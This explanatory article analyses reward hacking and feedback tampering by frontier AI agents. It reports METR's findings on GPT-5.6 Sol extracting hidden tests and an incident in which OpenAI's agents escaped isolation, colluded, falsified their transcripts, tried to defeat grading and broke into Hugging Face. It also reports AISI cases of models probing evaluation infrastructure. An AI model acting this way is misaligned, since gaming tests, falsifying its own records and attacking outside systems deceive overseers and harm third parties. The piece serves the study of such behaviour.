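The right way to score the cheating attempts depends on what the model would have done without cheating, which nobody observed. It might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underrate it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Undetected cheating also counts as success in all three, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

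According to Transformer, the usual method, taken at face value, puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also doubted that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. METR had no equivalent of REALab's true return, so it had to find the cheating before it could reconstruct one.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows, which is much broader than tampering. In one of its examples, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both are closer to reward gaming than to tampering, because the scorer still reported correctly whether the answer passed, but passing no longer showed that the model had solved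 the problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, relayed OpenAI's report that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. In August, two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research published a different interpretation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, and wrote that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked.

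The benchmark, ExploitGym, tells an agent to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and return a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are unintentionally impossible to attack in the specified way, so agents given those tasks could pass only by cheating. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages and began working together on a way to cheat. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation* that within four hours they had a method for working out the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack.

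As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flag they had and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that their transcripts would also be checked, and that any flag obtained in the wrong way would be disqualified. They spent the next days trying to defeat this second check, which OpenAI had not implemented. Some tried to replace the target software with a version that really had the necessary weakness. Others worked on falsifying the record of their own actions or on interfering with the grading process. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, many hoping that records of other runs would contain clues about the scorer.

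At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained falsified entries that showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests of the technique. They saw no agent use it to obtain a false pass, and the agents found no general way past the imagined check during the period investigated.

This behaviour is more like that of Michael Cohen's hypothetical agent, which tests competing explanations of where its reward comes from, than that of REALab's block-movers. The agents formed a theory of the scorer and spent effort gathering evidence about it. Their theory was wrong, which suggests that a capable system can work hard to corrupt feedback that is easier to obtain than its theory implies. One agent prepared an experiment that might interfere with the scoring, but dropped it after judging that it could help in fewer than 5% of cases and had a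 more than 10% chance of spoiling the agent's own submission. Cohen's second assumption requires an agent to weigh the value of information against the possible harm of seeking it, as this one did.

Other agents risked failing their own tasks to send the group information about the scorer, which could no longer help the senders once they had submitted. Neither Cohen's argument nor REALab would suggest this behavior. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to take the risk. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behavior, but the investigation did not cover that question.

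The existence of the falsified entries is more certain than any explanation of them. The account of motives relies on the agents' written reasoning, which was too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report.

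### How common it is

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, defining cheating as taking out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts to a goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. A language model reviewed the transcripts and may have missed cases, so the measured rates are lower bounds. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for leaked answers.

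In one case, AISI had accidentally set the model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Anthropic also measures how models behave when a task has no honest solution. The table shows hacking rates from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, as reported in *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card. The anti-hack prompt is an added instruction not to cheat.

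| Impossible tasks | Model | Without anti-hack prompt | With anti-hack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every condition, and the instruction reduced its hacking rate by about half on coding and by more than two-thirds on computer use. Opus 4.6's rate on computer use rose with the instruction, which may be noise. All four coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, so each sample could have included only 40 attempts.

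These percentages aren't directly comparable with o3's 1%, because an agent given an impossible task can only cheat or fail, whereas most of METR's tasks had honest solutions. REALab was at the other extreme, because its designers made sure an agent could do well without touching the blocks. Models also cheat on tasks that are possible. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes frontier models exploiting the evaluation infrastructure on challenging but realistic tasks that required making software run faster.

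### Which cases are tampering

The reports use "cheating" and "reward hacking" for a wide range of behaviour. Only some of it is tampering, if tampering means corrupting feedback rather than exploiting a poor objective.

| Case | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| o3 replaces the timing functions | Tampering | The recorded time is false |
| GPT-5.6 Sol extracts hidden tests or answers | Reward gaming | The scorer works, but a pass means less |
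| OpenAI's agents work out the flag without the attack | Preparation for reward gaming | The flag is genuine but poor evidence of an attack |
| OpenAI's agents falsify their transcripts | Attempted tampering | They meant to mislead the scorer |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Neither | They were looking for information about the scorer |
| Models in AISI's tests search online for solutions | Reward gaming | The scorer works as designed |
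| A model tries to reach AISI's infrastructure | Unclear | It may have wanted to read the answer or change the result |
| Claude models hack impossible tasks | Mixed or unknown | The rates do not separate altered tests from other tricks |

REALab counts tampering when the observed feedback differs from the true feedback. OpenAI's scorer apparently never read the falsified transcripts, so altering them could not have changed a score, and a measure like REALab's would have recorded no tampering. An agent's beliefs about its scorer matter little in a small room where it reads a number off two blocks. But with a system that plans, an evaluator who checks only for altered scores will miss failed and mistaken attempts.

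Classification also depends on knowing what the designer wanted. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found nine problems with ambiguous descriptions. In some of these, the tests accepted an arbitrary answer that a model could hardly produce without hard-coding it or modifying the tests. Models hacked the nine problems much more often than the others, and the paper considers it debatable what a model should do on them. A high hacking rate on such problems may be due more to the test's design than to the model's tendency to hack.

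### Why the mechanism is unknown

In REALab, Uesato and colleagues trained otherwise identical agents with and without decoupling, so they could trace tampering to the learning algorithm. Nobody outside the companies that develop commercial models can do this for those models, because the companies keep the training details private. At least three explanations fit the behaviour observed in these models.

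One possible explanation for the tampering is the mechanism in the toy worlds. If some of a model's training tasks had scorers it could fool, training would have strengthened the tricks that fooled them, and the model would use those tricks again in tests. Anthropic's experiments with its production coding environments show that this can happen.

A model could also learn to tamper without ever being rewarded for tampering. Unlike REALab's agents, it starts reinforcement learning with knowledge of software tests, graders and ways around them, because it was trained on a great deal of text about them. Training that rewards only legitimate passes might still teach it to make tests pass by any means it knows.

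Some of the behaviour may instead come from misunderstanding the rules. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks could reflect genuine misunderstanding in some cases. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents there recognised in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical.

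The available evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The Hugging Face attack began in a benchmark run, but OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The behaviour could therefore have been rewarded before July, but it is unknown whether it was. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The Decoder reports that, shortly before that agreement, METR had urged companies to record such incidents and trace the motives behind them to training conditions, ideally with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work.

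A developer could test the toy explanation by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with scorers it can fool and one with secured scorers, and comparing how often each copy tampers in a new test. If both copies tampered equally often, rewarded tampering in training could not be the main cause.

### What the toy work predicted

Anyone who has set an exam or paid a bonus based on sales could have predicted, without REALab, that a capable system might alter an exposed timer. Programmers also knew from the boat race and similar cases that learning systems exploit loopholes.

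The more specific forecast, that tampering would become more common as agents improve, has been less accurate. AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect the behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable of the two Anthropic models in the table, hacked less often. These results don't refute the toy argument, because it concerns the incentive a training method creates, and developers have changed their methods between models. They do count against predicting future tampering rates from capability trends. Capability seems to matter more for what an attempt can achieve. OpenAI's agents together achieved results that the investigators believed no single agent of similar ability would have achieved alone.

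REALab's result about detectors is more useful here, because developers now have to decide whether to train against the signals they use to detect misbehaviour. An agent penalised by a tampering detector learned to tamper in a way the detector missed. METR has a similar concern about language models. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But it said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to hide intentions there.

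The toy experiments did not reveal several things that now matter in practice, such as cooperation among hundreds of agents or the effect of a single sentence of instruction. Frontier systems have also not yet borne out the most extreme forecast in this literature, that an advanced agent would seize power to secure its reward. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The report covers March to June, before the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents gained extensive access to another company's systems, though apparently to pass a test.

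The toy work contributed most to the prediction that decoupled approval removes an incentive to tamper that ordinary approval training leaves in place. Without that work, it would not have been obvious that rating an action the agent did not take could make its feedback safer. None of these incidents involved a model known to have been trained with decoupled approval, so they are not evidence for or against the prediction.
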